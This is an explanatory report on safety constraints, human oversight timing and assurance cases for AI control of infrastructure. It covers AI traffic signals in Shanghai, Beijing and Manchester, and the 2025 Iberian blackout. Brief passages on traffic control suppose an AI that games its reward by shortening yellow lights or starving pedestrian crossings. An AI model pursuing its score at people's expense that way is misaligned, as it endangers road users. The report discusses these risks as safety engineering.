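# Assurance cases and safety constraints for real-time AI control of critical infrastructure

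## How infrastructure is controlled and what an assurance case is

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that supplies a society with electricity, water, transport and similar services. Computers run most of it from minute to minute by opening valves, switching circuit breakers and changing traffic lights. Artificial intelligence (AI) now sets traffic signals in large cities, and utilities and researchers are trying or proposing it for power and water. A wrong command can injure people, and often nobody has time to check each command before it takes effect. Engineers therefore put safety constraints on the AI, which limit what it can do to the equipment. They also write an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system has a required property (here, safety) in stated conditions. Both practices are older than these AI systems.

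### The control loop and the layers above it

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the loop works. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, applies the correction to the physical process, and the sensor measures the result. In house heating, for example, the thermostat compares the air temperature with a setpoint of 20 °C and fires the boiler when the rooms are too cold. The air in the rooms is the process. A timer that fires the boiler at six every morning, however warm the house is, is called open loop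 because it doesn't use this feedback.

Control loops can be nested. An outer loop may compute the setpoint that an inner loop holds, much as a heating app might turn the thermostat down when everyone has gone out. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

Engineers commonly draw the whole structure with the Purdue model, which ranks networks by their distance from the physical process. The layers and AI uses in the table below come from guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The speeds come from NIST and the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of a standard for connecting factory control to business software. The two schemes number their levels differently, so the match between layer and speed is approximate.

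| Layer | What is there | Typical speed | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices (level 0) | Sensors, valves, motors | Under a second | Source of training data |
| Local controllers (level 1) | Programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that run one machine or process | Under a second | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
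| Local supervision (level 2) | Operator screens, and software that collects readings from remote sites and returns commands | Seconds to about a minute between readings | Early warning of equipment faults |
| Site-wide supervision (level 3) | Stored plant data, maintenance, production scheduling | Seconds to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| Business networks (levels 4 and 5) | Logistics, planning, company-wide analysis | Days to months | Language models and AI agents for office processes, analysis of exported plant data |

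"Real time" means different things at different layers. For site-wide supervision, the OPC Foundation counts information as real-time if it arrives within a few seconds. For business software, a few hours after the end of a shift is soon enough. Protective relays, which open a breaker when they detect a fault on a power line, have much tighter limits. Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues design relay systems that keep working after an intrusion, and these systems have to meet a limit of a quarter of one power cycle, or 4.167 milliseconds.

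### Advice, setpoints and direct commands

How much an AI's error matters depends largely on what stands between its output and the equipment. When an AI only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. Its designers chose this over a single recommendation because people who can only accept or reject one tend to rely on the machine too much or too little.

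Most AI in industrial plants still has a supporting role. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), AI currently helps engineers select, program and commission controllers, or connects to the control logic through a vendor's interface, while the conventional controller remains the core of the system.

An AI that chooses setpoints goes further: it changes the target and leaves the existing controller to reach it. Any limits engineers have built into that controller, such as how fast a valve may move, still apply. These limits help protect against erratic commands but do little against a wrong target, since the controller will hold a dangerous pressure as steadily as a safe one.

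With direct command, the AI opens the breaker or changes the traffic light. No ordinary controller remains to smooth out its errors, so separate safety functions have to provide protection. In a home heating system, for example, an advising app suggests 18 °C for the night, a setpoint app sets the thermostat to 18 °C, and an app with direct command switches the burner on and off.

### Safety functions

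Ordinary control keeps a process near its target. When the process becomes dangerous, a safety function acts to bring the equipment to a safe state, in which the hazard is under control. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as a wet floor that could cause a fall.

The simplest safety function is an interlock, a fixed rule or device that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the commands it receives. In a gas boiler, an interlock closes the gas valve if the flame goes out, whatever the thermostat setting. The closed valve is the boiler's safe state. Chemical, refinery and nuclear plants have a larger version, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. NIST notes that designers often keep this system independent of the ordinary control system so that a control failure cannot disable it, though some newer products combine the two.

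Many systems have no safe state as convenient as a closed gas valve. Traffic signals can switch to flashing, but a water utility that stops all its pumps loses pressure in the pipes, and shutting down a power grid causes the blackout its operator is trying to prevent. Such systems need a fallback controller, which is simpler and well understood, and takes over when operators stop or distrust the AI. For example, the old wall thermostat takes over when the heating app crashes. These systems may also have a run-time monitor, which checks each AI command or the state of the plant during operation and can block or replace the command. A simple example is a thermostat that rejects any target above 25 °C, regardless of where the request came from.

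Safeguards can fail together even in systems without AI. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) describe such a failure at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain. A level sensor on a storage tank failed, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent switch that should then have shut off the incoming fuel also failed. The tank overflowed, and an explosion followed.

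The number of interlock trips is a poor measure of an AI controller on its own. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) reports tests of AI supervision of chemical processes. A supervisor could avoid nearly every trip and still break operating constraints heavily, intervene in two-thirds of normal disturbances and lose product. The results also depended on the AI's input. In one scenario, the researchers added a single derived quantity, the deviation from the operating target, to the summary of plant data that the model received. This eliminated an error of 13.6 mole per cent in the product grade, with no change to the model or the prompt. A safety argument for such a controller therefore has to cover that summary as well as the model.

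### Human approval, human supervision and time

Under human approval, or "human in the loop", an AI command takes effect only after a person accepts it. For example, the heating app proposes 18 °C and waits for the user to tap to accept. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", commands take effect immediately while a person watches and can intervene. In this case, the app lowers the temperature, and anyone who feels cold can turn it back up. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) treats approval as part of the decision itself, whereas supervision allows only an override. According to the paper, higher autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor and interrupt the system and take back control in time.

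"In time" is the difficult part. NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, and in the same list of design considerations warns that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. Whether both can hold in a given system is a matter of arithmetic:

**detection time + AI computing time + human decision time + actuation time < available time**

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until the system registers it. Actuation time is how long the valve, breaker or signal takes to carry out the command. Available time runs from the start of the fault until it is too late to prevent the harm. If a boiler fails on a freezing night, the pipes may take hours to burst, so the household has time to notice and call someone. A protective relay has about four milliseconds, which is too short for a person to approve its action.

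Process engineers use a closely related quantity called process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, cites the international standard IEC 61508, which defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Available time can be a little shorter, because the event may become unavoidable before it happens. For example, heat already in a vessel can keep raising the pressure after the valve has closed.

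Akintoye and Harrow, process engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, show how to estimate process safety time for a real design. They start the clock at the alarm and divide the remaining margin by the speed at which the process is using it up:

**process safety time ≈ (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change**

One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute, an illustrative rate, the operator would have ten minutes before it reached the limit. Real processes rarely change at a constant rate, so they checked their estimates in a dynamic simulation of the plant, a unit that separates xylene. They simulated three faults: a loss of refrigerant that overheated the compressor, a closed valve that raised the pressure in a distillation column, and a loss of feed that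 drained the liquid from the bottom of the column. An industry guideline from 2007 recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three faults left far less time, and Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm requiring an operator's response was not an effective layer of protection against them.

No AI took part in that study, but the result also applies to human approval of an AI's proposals. The operator's response time includes detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding and acting. An AI that diagnoses the fault and proposes a remedy might shorten the first steps, but it also gives the operator something new to check. Experiments are needed to test whether people can soundly approve in two minutes a decision that used to take them twenty.

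The smaller terms in the sum can matter just as much. NIST gives the example of a control centre that collects readings from its field sites every 5 seconds or every 60. Suppose a fault leaves 120 seconds to respond, of which the AI takes 2 and the valve takes 10. The operator then has at least 103 seconds to decide if the centre collects readings every 5 seconds, but at least 48 if it collects them every 60.

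Communication delays add to the total response time. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Latency Implications for Grid Communications* (2024) divides them into the time a signal takes to travel, the time needed to put the message on the line, time spent in queues, and processing time in each device, including the firewalls that inspect traffic. Older utility networks had fixed delays, but delays on the internet-style networks that replaced them grow with congestion, so an average measured on a quiet day is the wrong figure to use in the total. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, which leaves a wide margin. A note from InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, raises the question of what that figure is based on. It seems to be a judgement about how cautious to be.

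Under human supervision, routine commands go through without a human decision, but the person's response time still counts in the inequality. When the AI's own command is the fault, the available time starts at that command, and the supervisor has to notice, understand and reverse it before that time runs out. For a fast process this can be harder than approving commands in advance, because nothing prompts the supervisor to look.

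### What an assurance case contains

Even when a design includes interlocks and time budgets, someone has to show that together they make the system safe enough. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will do what its makers intend in a stated use and setting. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

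A landlord could write an assurance case for a boiler. The claim is "This boiler is safe to run this winter." The context limits the claim to this model, in this house, running on natural gas. The strategy is how the argument proceeds, perhaps by addressing each way the boiler could hurt someone. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, for instance that nobody blocks the flue. The evidence is the carbon monoxide reading an engineer took in October.

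Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws these parts as a diagram. A claim becomes a "goal" in a rectangle, a strategy goes in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence becomes a "solution" in a circle. An assumption goes in an oval marked A. An arrow with a solid head leads from a claim to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head leads to context or assumptions. The arrows may never form a circle, so no claim can end up supporting itself. Here is a small invented example, with plain boxes for all three elements:

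```
+-------------------------------+          +---------------------------+
| GOAL G1                       |          | CONTEXT C1                |
| The pump stops before outlet  | -------▷ | Pump station 3, with its  |
| pressure reaches 10 bar       |          | present pump and pipes    |
+-------------------------------+          +---------------------------+
                |
                ▼
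+-------------------------------+
| SOLUTION Sn1                  |
| Report of the pressure trip   |
| test, 4 March                 |
+-------------------------------+
```

The downward arrow represents the claim that the test report is enough to establish the goal. SCSC states that drawing the arrow does not make this claim true. The arrow does let a reader see the claim and challenge it. For example, the test may have raised the pressure slowly, while a valve slamming shut would raise it in a second. A specific reason for doubt like this is called a defeater.

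Larger cases split the top claim many times before they reach evidence. One of SCSC's illustrations argues that a system is safe because all hazards have been eliminated, assuming that "all credible hazards have been identified". In GSN, an assumption is drawn as an oval and applies to everything beneath it, so the whole argument can depend on one unproved statement.

### Where safety cases came from

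*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of assurance cases in safety-critical industries back more than fifty years. In Britain, the decisive event for the oil industry was the 1988 fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. In the same period, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how arguments are built.

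The aerospace, rail and nuclear power industries also use safety cases. In the nuclear, automotive and healthcare industries, producers use them to show regulators that a system meets certification standards. Standards that endorse them include ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles. Reviewers may have a lot to read. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

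All these industries wrote their cases for predictable equipment. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, such cases assume that engineers work from a precise specification, that the same input produces the same output, and that analysts can list the ways in which components fail. Generative AI models, the paper's main concern, meet few of these conditions. Developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it. The behaviour of a small fixed model inside a signal controller is easier to describe precisely, though it is still learned from data rather than written out line by line. If an operator relies on another company's model and the supplier updates it without notice, the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

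## Traffic signals run by AI in Beijing, Shanghai and Manchester

Shanghai's traffic police began testing an AI model on the city's signals in March 2025. By the end of that year it was working at 360 junctions. *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) gave a target of 1,800 by the end of October 2026. Xinhua (新华社), China's state news agency, counted more than 1,200 in July (*疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵*, 2026), and Zhou (周) counted more than 1,800 in December (*上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源*, 2026). Two districts of Beijing run smaller systems, and Greater Manchester in England had a learned controller on live junctions as early as 2020.

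These systems change how long the lights stay green and sometimes the order in which they turn green. In an ordinary installation, a lower layer of older, simpler equipment controls whether two crossing streams of traffic can ever have a green light at the same time.

### What the AI changes, and how often

According to Yang's (杨, 2026) report on a police press conference in Shanghai, officers trained the model by supplying more than 950,000 items of knowledge about roads, signals, signs and the causes of jams, and experienced officers helped to tune it 48 times. Early versions classified cars that had stopped for pedestrians as congestion. The police then sorted more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles held up at a junction, and after five rounds of retraining the accuracy of these alerts rose from 84.4 to 96.7 per cent, which leaves about one alert in thirty wrong.

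With the system, congestion alerts take 5 to 10 seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes, and new timing plans take effect in real time instead of after one or two weeks. The old delay was bad for traffic, but it gave engineers time to review a plan before it took effect. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes a simulation module that can assess a measure in advance. Neither account reports whether every plan has to go through it.

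People still decide the larger changes. According to Xinhua, the first version could only adjust signals, while the newer one also proposes changes to lanes and to whole groups of signals. Zhou describes one such case in Wujiaochang, a shopping district that 125,000 motor vehicles pass through each day. The AI traced the jams mainly to one junction, where the bicycle lane was too narrow and cars turning left met a red light at the next junction and filled the short road between the two. The AI recommended widening the lane and holding back right-turning cars when the bicycle queue grew long. The traffic police then set the control plan, in which the next junction starts clearing its queue 12 seconds before the first one releases more cars. The right-turn light now comes on automatically when bicycles back up.

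An AI system has taken over the signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June 2026. *Beijing Daily* (北京日报), in *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), bases its description mostly on information from the contractor, Qianfang Technology. Of the system's five software agents, one diagnoses more than 30 kinds of traffic event, another writes a new timing plan, and a third sends it to the signals. The contractor calls this a fully closed loop. Each round of inspection takes 15 to 20 minutes, and replaces the work of officers who went through reports junction by junction. Officers also used to adjust the lights by hand at rush hour.

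An AI system in Beijing's Haidian district controls traffic lights at 19 junctions using cameras and a live three-dimensional copy of the traffic. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, identifies the company behind it as ZKBRAIN. *Beijing Daily*'s *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that the AI model produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. The 15 seconds appear to be a built-in maximum, which would make them the only limit on the AI's commands given in the Chinese reports. In July, Jingbao Net's (京报网) *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) still described 13 of these junctions as a pilot area.

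People could realistically supervise both systems, but they could hardly approve every command. If the Chaoyang software proposed one change per junction in each round, a single officer would have 14 to 20 seconds to review each change, all day long. In Haidian, a new plan for each of 19 junctions every 50 seconds would leave an officer less than 3 seconds per plan.

Vivacity Labs, a company, developed the Manchester system with the public body Transport for Greater Manchester. The system was trained in a traffic simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. David Watts, an engineer at the transport body, told Searles, an interviewer for *CiTTi Magazine*, that the AI might reorder the stages (the sets of green lights shown together), extend a stage for cyclists or give pedestrians longer, but that it would keep "all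 safety critical features".

By 2021 a single agent was controlling five junctions, according to Vivacity Labs' own account in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. At one of them, Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, the company let the agent run from 7 am to 7 pm without anyone watching. Its engineers had written alerts to call staff if something went wrong. Because a person looked only when the software raised an alert, safety depended on how complete the list of alerts was.

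### The reported gains

| Where and when | Junctions | Reported gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, January 2026 (Yang) | 360 | Average speed up 12.9% | Outside navigation company's data |
| Shanghai, July 2026 (Xinhua) | Over 1,200 | Speed up 4.1% at junctions, 14.3% on main roads, 12% across areas | Not named |
| Shanghai, December 2026 (Zhou) | Over 1,800 | Speed up 11.9%, 13.4% and 10.6% on the same three measures | Traffic police's figures |
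| Chaoyang, August 2026 (*Beijing Daily*) | 62 | Delay down at least 15% on average at main junctions; stops on main roads down 25.2% | "Monitoring", no body named |
| Haidian, June 2026 (*Beijing Daily*) | 13 of the 19 | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Not named |
| Manchester, 2021 (Highways News) | Key routes | Journey times down 30% | Vivacity Labs |

The Shanghai figures are hard to reconcile. Yang gives the speeds behind the January result as 21.87 and 24.53 km/h, a rise of 12.2 per cent rather than 12.9. This small gap may come from a different way of averaging. The later jump, from 4.1 to 11.9 per cent, is larger. If the first 1,200 junctions had stayed at a gain of 4.1 per cent, the 600 added after July would have needed an average gain of about 27 per cent to bring the overall figure to 11.9. A change in the baseline or the method seems more likely.

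The police also started with key and congested junctions. Junctions chosen when congestion is at its worst tend to improve somewhat anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the AI's effect. Vivacity Labs used a better design at Trinity Way, where it compared its agent with another control method at the same junction. But the company was measuring its own product, and Watts said that the pandemic had curtailed some of the comparisons. The company also reported 45 per cent less waiting, but only in simulation.

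None of the gains in the table is in safety. The closest result is in Zhou's report on Wujiaochang, where evening-peak alerts for conflicts between cars and bicycles fell from more than 300 a day to between 20 and 30. The traffic system itself generates these alerts. Road deaths across Shanghai fell by 7 per cent in 2025, but the police attributed that to enforcement, and the AI reached only 360 junctions that year.

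### The layers beneath the AI

To switch the green light from a main road to a side street, the AI sends a request to the local controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet. The controller then takes the junction's signals through a fixed sequence.

The controller first checks whether the main road has had its minimum green. If not, the request waits, because drivers who have just started to move don't expect to stop again at once. People may also be crossing the side street, alongside the main-road traffic. The pedestrian clearance must give someone who stepped off the kerb at the last permitted moment enough time to reach the other side, which is 10 seconds for a 12-metre road at 1.2 metres a second.

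Next comes yellow. Its length follows from how cars brake:

**yellow time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

With a reaction time of 1 second, a speed of 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) and comfortable braking at 3.05 m/s², the yellow light has to last 1 + 13.9 ÷ 6.1, or about 3.3 seconds. The car covers 13.9 metres in the first second and another 31.6 metres while braking. A driver less than about 45 metres from the line when the light turns yellow can't stop comfortably and has to drive on, and covering 45 metres at 50 km/h takes 3.3 seconds.

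Engineers do not let the AI change the length of the yellow light, because rewarding it for moving traffic would favour shortening a phase in which few vehicles move. If the AI could cut the yellow to 2 seconds, a car would cover only 28 metres before the red. Drivers between 28 and 45 metres from the line could neither stop comfortably nor reach it in time.

After the yellow, every approach shows red for a moment so that the last car can leave the junction before the side street gets its green. A car 5 metres long travelling at 50 km/h needs 1.8 seconds to clear a 20-metre junction. The AI can only choose how long the green lasts, between the minimum and whatever maximum the engineers have set.

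Many cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, a separate device wired to the lamp circuits that serves as the junction's interlock. It holds its own table of the greens that may be lit together. If it detects a forbidden pair, it cuts off the controller and puts the junction into flashing mode, typically in about half a second. In Britain the signals usually go dark instead. Flashing is the safe state because no driver sees a green light and assumes the junction is clear, though traffic is slow and drivers have to work out priority themselves.

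### Built-in limits and learned limits

Engineers can also restrict the AI itself so that it never makes a forbidden request. Müller and Sabatelli did this in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simulation of a junction in Lemgo, Germany. Their AI chose from eight phases, each a complete set of red and green lights, and none of them gave green to fully conflicting streams of traffic.

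Switching directly between two phases can be dangerous even when each is safe on its own. So before every decision, the software marks each phase with a 1 if the junction may move to it now and a 0 if it may not, based on the current phase and how long it has lasted. Müller and Sabatelli call this an action mask. For example, the junction cannot switch directly from west-east traffic to north-south traffic. It must first stay all-red for more than six seconds.

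Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.6 to the direct jump, 0.3 to staying put and 0.1 to all-red. The mask sets the 0.6 to zero, and the other two rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The direct jump cannot happen, however badly the AI has learned.

Müller and Sabatelli used the same technique for comfort. Their AI sometimes ended a green phase, held every signal at red, then returned to the same green because more cars had arrived. They added a rule against this, which made training more stable but traffic flow slightly worse.

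*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, handles limits differently. Its three constraints concern how long lights stay green and how often the controllers skip a green or a phase. The controllers learn to respect them through a penalty. In simplified form:

**training score = traffic reward − λ × (violations − permitted violations)**

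The weight λ (lambda) rises during training while violations exceed the permitted level, and falls when they are rare. On traffic data from three cities, the method, MAPPO-LCE, earned on average 10 to 13 per cent more reward than three alternatives. But with the green-time limit in force on one of the data sets, its reported throughput was lower than that of two of the alternatives.

A penalty during training makes violations rare on average in traffic like that of the training data, but nothing blocks an individual violation once training is over. If each of 1,200 junctions changes phase every minute, the city has about 1.7 million changes a day. A rule that a learned controller broke once in 100,000 changes would be broken 17 times a day across the city. That may be tolerable for a preference such as not skipping a quiet side street too often, which engineers might want to bend in heavy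 traffic anyway, but not for rules that set the yellow time or prevent crossing traffic from getting green at the same time. A sensible design can use learned penalties within a set of fixed limits.

### When the checking layer is faulty

Fixed limits shift trust from the AI to the tables and code that hold them. Müller and Sabatelli's guarantee holds only if their map of permitted changes is correct. There is reason to check the map, because *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, November 2026) reported 17 faults in three conventional controllers, two of which other teams had already tried out at real junctions. The effects included conflicting greens, clearance times that were too short and shortened time for pedestrians. Seven of the faults appeared without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a breakdown.

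One controller's table of conflicting movements omitted three pairs of crossing paths, and the controller gave both paths in each pair a green light at the same time. An action mask built from that table would have allowed an AI to do the same.

Another system had a second controller to check the first. Its developers wrote the two in different programming languages, a common precaution against the same mistake appearing in both. The checker had faults, however. The two controllers disagreed from start-up, and one of the checker's comparisons accepted a mismatch it should have rejected. When Gao and Liu shut the checker down, the main controller kept its green light on and continued to report normal operation. In their corrected version, losing the checker turns every light red.

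Gao and Liu tested the software without the physical monitors in the cabinets. At a real junction, a monitor might have caught the conflicting greens, but not necessarily the other problems. A monitor that checks only for forbidden pairs of greens cannot detect that a pedestrian has been given 5 seconds instead of 10.

### Hazards that no interlock catches

A junction can harm people even when its tables and monitors are faultless and it shows only permitted signals. In the jam at Wujiaochang, cars released by one junction filled the short road before the next, and the queue backed up. If a similar road crossed a railway, the queue would stand on the tracks. The controller and the conflict monitor would detect nothing unusual, since every green was permitted. Preventing this requires a separate safeguard, such as a detector for queues beyond the crossing or a link to the railway signals that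 clears the road before a train arrives.

Ambulances are a problem because they are rare. If the AI's score is the average delay of 10,000 vehicles, holding one ambulance for a minute changes that score by 0.006 seconds. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, point out that most simulations for training such controllers assume cars of one size with one free-flow speed, although real junctions also serve buses, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. Their review counts this among four obstacles to deployment, with unreliable detectors, unreliable communications and the difficulty of showing that a learned controller complies with standards. (They believed that nobody had yet deployed reinforcement learning on real signals, as did Müller and Sabatelli. The Manchester trials had already done so.)

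Pedestrians who wait too long may cross on red. In one of Gao and Liu's tests, steady demand on one phase kept a competing phase waiting for 600 seconds, longer than most pedestrians would wait. An AI that maximises vehicle speed could cause shorter delays of this kind without any software fault, by serving the crossing as seldom as its limits allow. A maximum waiting time for pedestrians would help, but only if someone thinks to include it in the fixed limits.

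A controller that receives false sensor readings can choose a signal phase that is permitted but wrong for the traffic on the road. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, built a program that sits between the sensors and the controller and reconstructs missing or corrupted readings from those that remain. The program is a diffusion model, the kind of AI best known for generating images from random noise.

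The researchers tested the program on an hour of real one-second readings from twelve detector channels at a junction in the morning peak. They disabled half of the channels and had the program fill the gaps using the working detectors, the previous four readings and the last signal phase. The filled-in data matched the true traffic much more closely than the damaged data did, and adjusting the program with a few samples from the site improved the match further. In separate simulations of networks in three cities, the program reduced average travel time by 12.75 per cent under sensor loss. When the readings were deliberately corrupted, the reduction was 6.77 per cent, although an older method did better in some of those tests.

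Li and colleagues also connected the program to roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller. The system ran for 9.16 hours and made a decision in 99.79 per cent of its one-second cycles. It made no decision in the other 69 cycles, about one every eight minutes. It never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. A roadside computer checked each recommendation before passing it on, and the commercial controller still enforced the phase and timing limits. Processing took about 38 milliseconds per cycle, the sum of two separately measured parts.

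Neither test showed that the program can cope with failed sensors on a live street. The recovery test used recorded data, so no car responded to a decision based on reconstructed readings, and the long run showed only that the equipment works together. The program also needs another component to flag bad readings, which Li and colleagues assumed would be available. Because the model fills gaps with normal traffic patterns, it is likely to be weakest when something abnormal is happening on the approach where the sensors have failed.

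If recovery fails, the junction needs a fallback controller, usually the fixed timing plan that the AI replaced. A commentary on the Chaoyang system in *The Beijing News* (新京报), *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), called for a plan for people to take over when equipment breaks, the weather turns extreme or the network goes down. A network failure could affect all 62 junctions together. A veteran Shanghai officer told Xinhua that before the AI came, most of the force spent the morning rush at the bottlenecks, adjusting lights by hand. Those officers now have other duties, so a city that relies on manual takeover has to keep enough of them trained and close enough to reach the junctions.

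## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the limits of human approval on a power grid

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for 16 hours, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official findings. Trains, telephones and traffic signals also failed. AI did not cause the blackout, but investigators have reconstructed most of it to the second, and the timings show roughly when a person could still have approved an action.

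ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events in the final half-minute. The most detailed record of the preceding half-hour is *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica is a party to the dispute over blame, but its account of what its operators did broadly matches the panel's.

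### From the first oscillation to the collapse

A generator or line "trips" when its protection equipment disconnects it. The last column below is a judgement based on the timings, not a finding of the panel.

| Local time | What happened | Room for a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Voltage and power flows in Iberia swung back and forth about 0.6 times a second | Yes. Operators switched in extra lines and cut exports to France |
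| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, one every five seconds, ran across the European grid | Yes. Operators switched in more lines and cut exports to France and Portugal |
| 12:22–12:32 | Voltage rose but stayed within Spain's limits | Yes. Operators switched in equipment that lowers voltage and asked for a gas plant to start |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Voltage rose steadily while large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW | Hardly: 57 seconds |
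| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW | No |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz tripped, 727 MW | Hardly: 19 seconds after Granada |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces began to trip, 928 MW | No |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding was under way | No |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were open | No |
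| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped and the system collapsed | No |

The underlying problem was high voltage. Voltage on a transmission grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power pushes the voltage up, and equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down. A power line does both:

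**net reactive power produced by a line = a × voltage² − b × current²**

Here a and b are constants that depend on the line. Suppose a line produces 60 units at normal voltage and absorbs 100 at full current, for a net absorption of 40. At half the current it absorbs a quarter as much, 25 units, so it produces a net 35. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

The operators' remedy for the oscillations had this effect. Switching in lines spread the current over more paths, and cutting exports reduced the total current. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the operators switched 11 lines, which calmed both oscillations but made the overvoltage worse. They followed a protocol that the French and Spanish operators had agreed in advance.

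The export cuts also reduced how much reactive power plants absorbed, which helps hold voltage down, though nobody in the control room had chosen this. Operators decided how large each cut should be, but the cheapest offers in the balancing market determined which plants would reduce their output. These offers came mainly from solar plants in the south. Spanish rules required such plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that absorbed 20 units at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW.

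Operators could counter the rise in voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these while the oscillations were lowering the voltage, and at 12:22 they began to reconnect them. By 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. The rest had to be switched in manually, and the grid collapsed before operators could finish.

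Each trip then raised the voltage, making further trips more likely. When the Granada transformer tripped, the grid lost 355 MW of generation and 165 Mvar of reactive power absorption. The voltage on the grid side of the substation rose from just under 418 kilovolts (kV) to 424 kV. Each later trip had the same effect on a larger scale. The grid had little margin for these rises because Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, and some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV. Other plants had protection settings below what the rules required.

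### How much time the operators had

Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the panel's factual findings, places the point of no return after the third group of trips, at about 12:33:18. Counting from 12:32:00, when the final climb in voltage began, operators had at most 78 seconds to act. If the control room needed 20 seconds of readings to tell the climb from ordinary drift, and the switches needed 10 seconds to operate, an operator would have had at most 48 seconds to understand the problem, pick reactors at several substations and give the orders. The usable time was shorter still, since a reactor switched in at the last moment could hardly have stopped a cascade already in progress.

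Counting from the Granada trip leaves 21 seconds to act, and the first 19 looked almost harmless. Engineers design a grid to survive the loss of any one element, so losing a single transformer is no reason for alarm. Grid-side voltage was also normal. Red Eléctrica infers that the overvoltage was on the power plants' side of the transformer, because the transformer's adjustable setting had not kept up with the rising grid voltage. An operator or an AI watching only the transmission grid would have missed the overvoltage.

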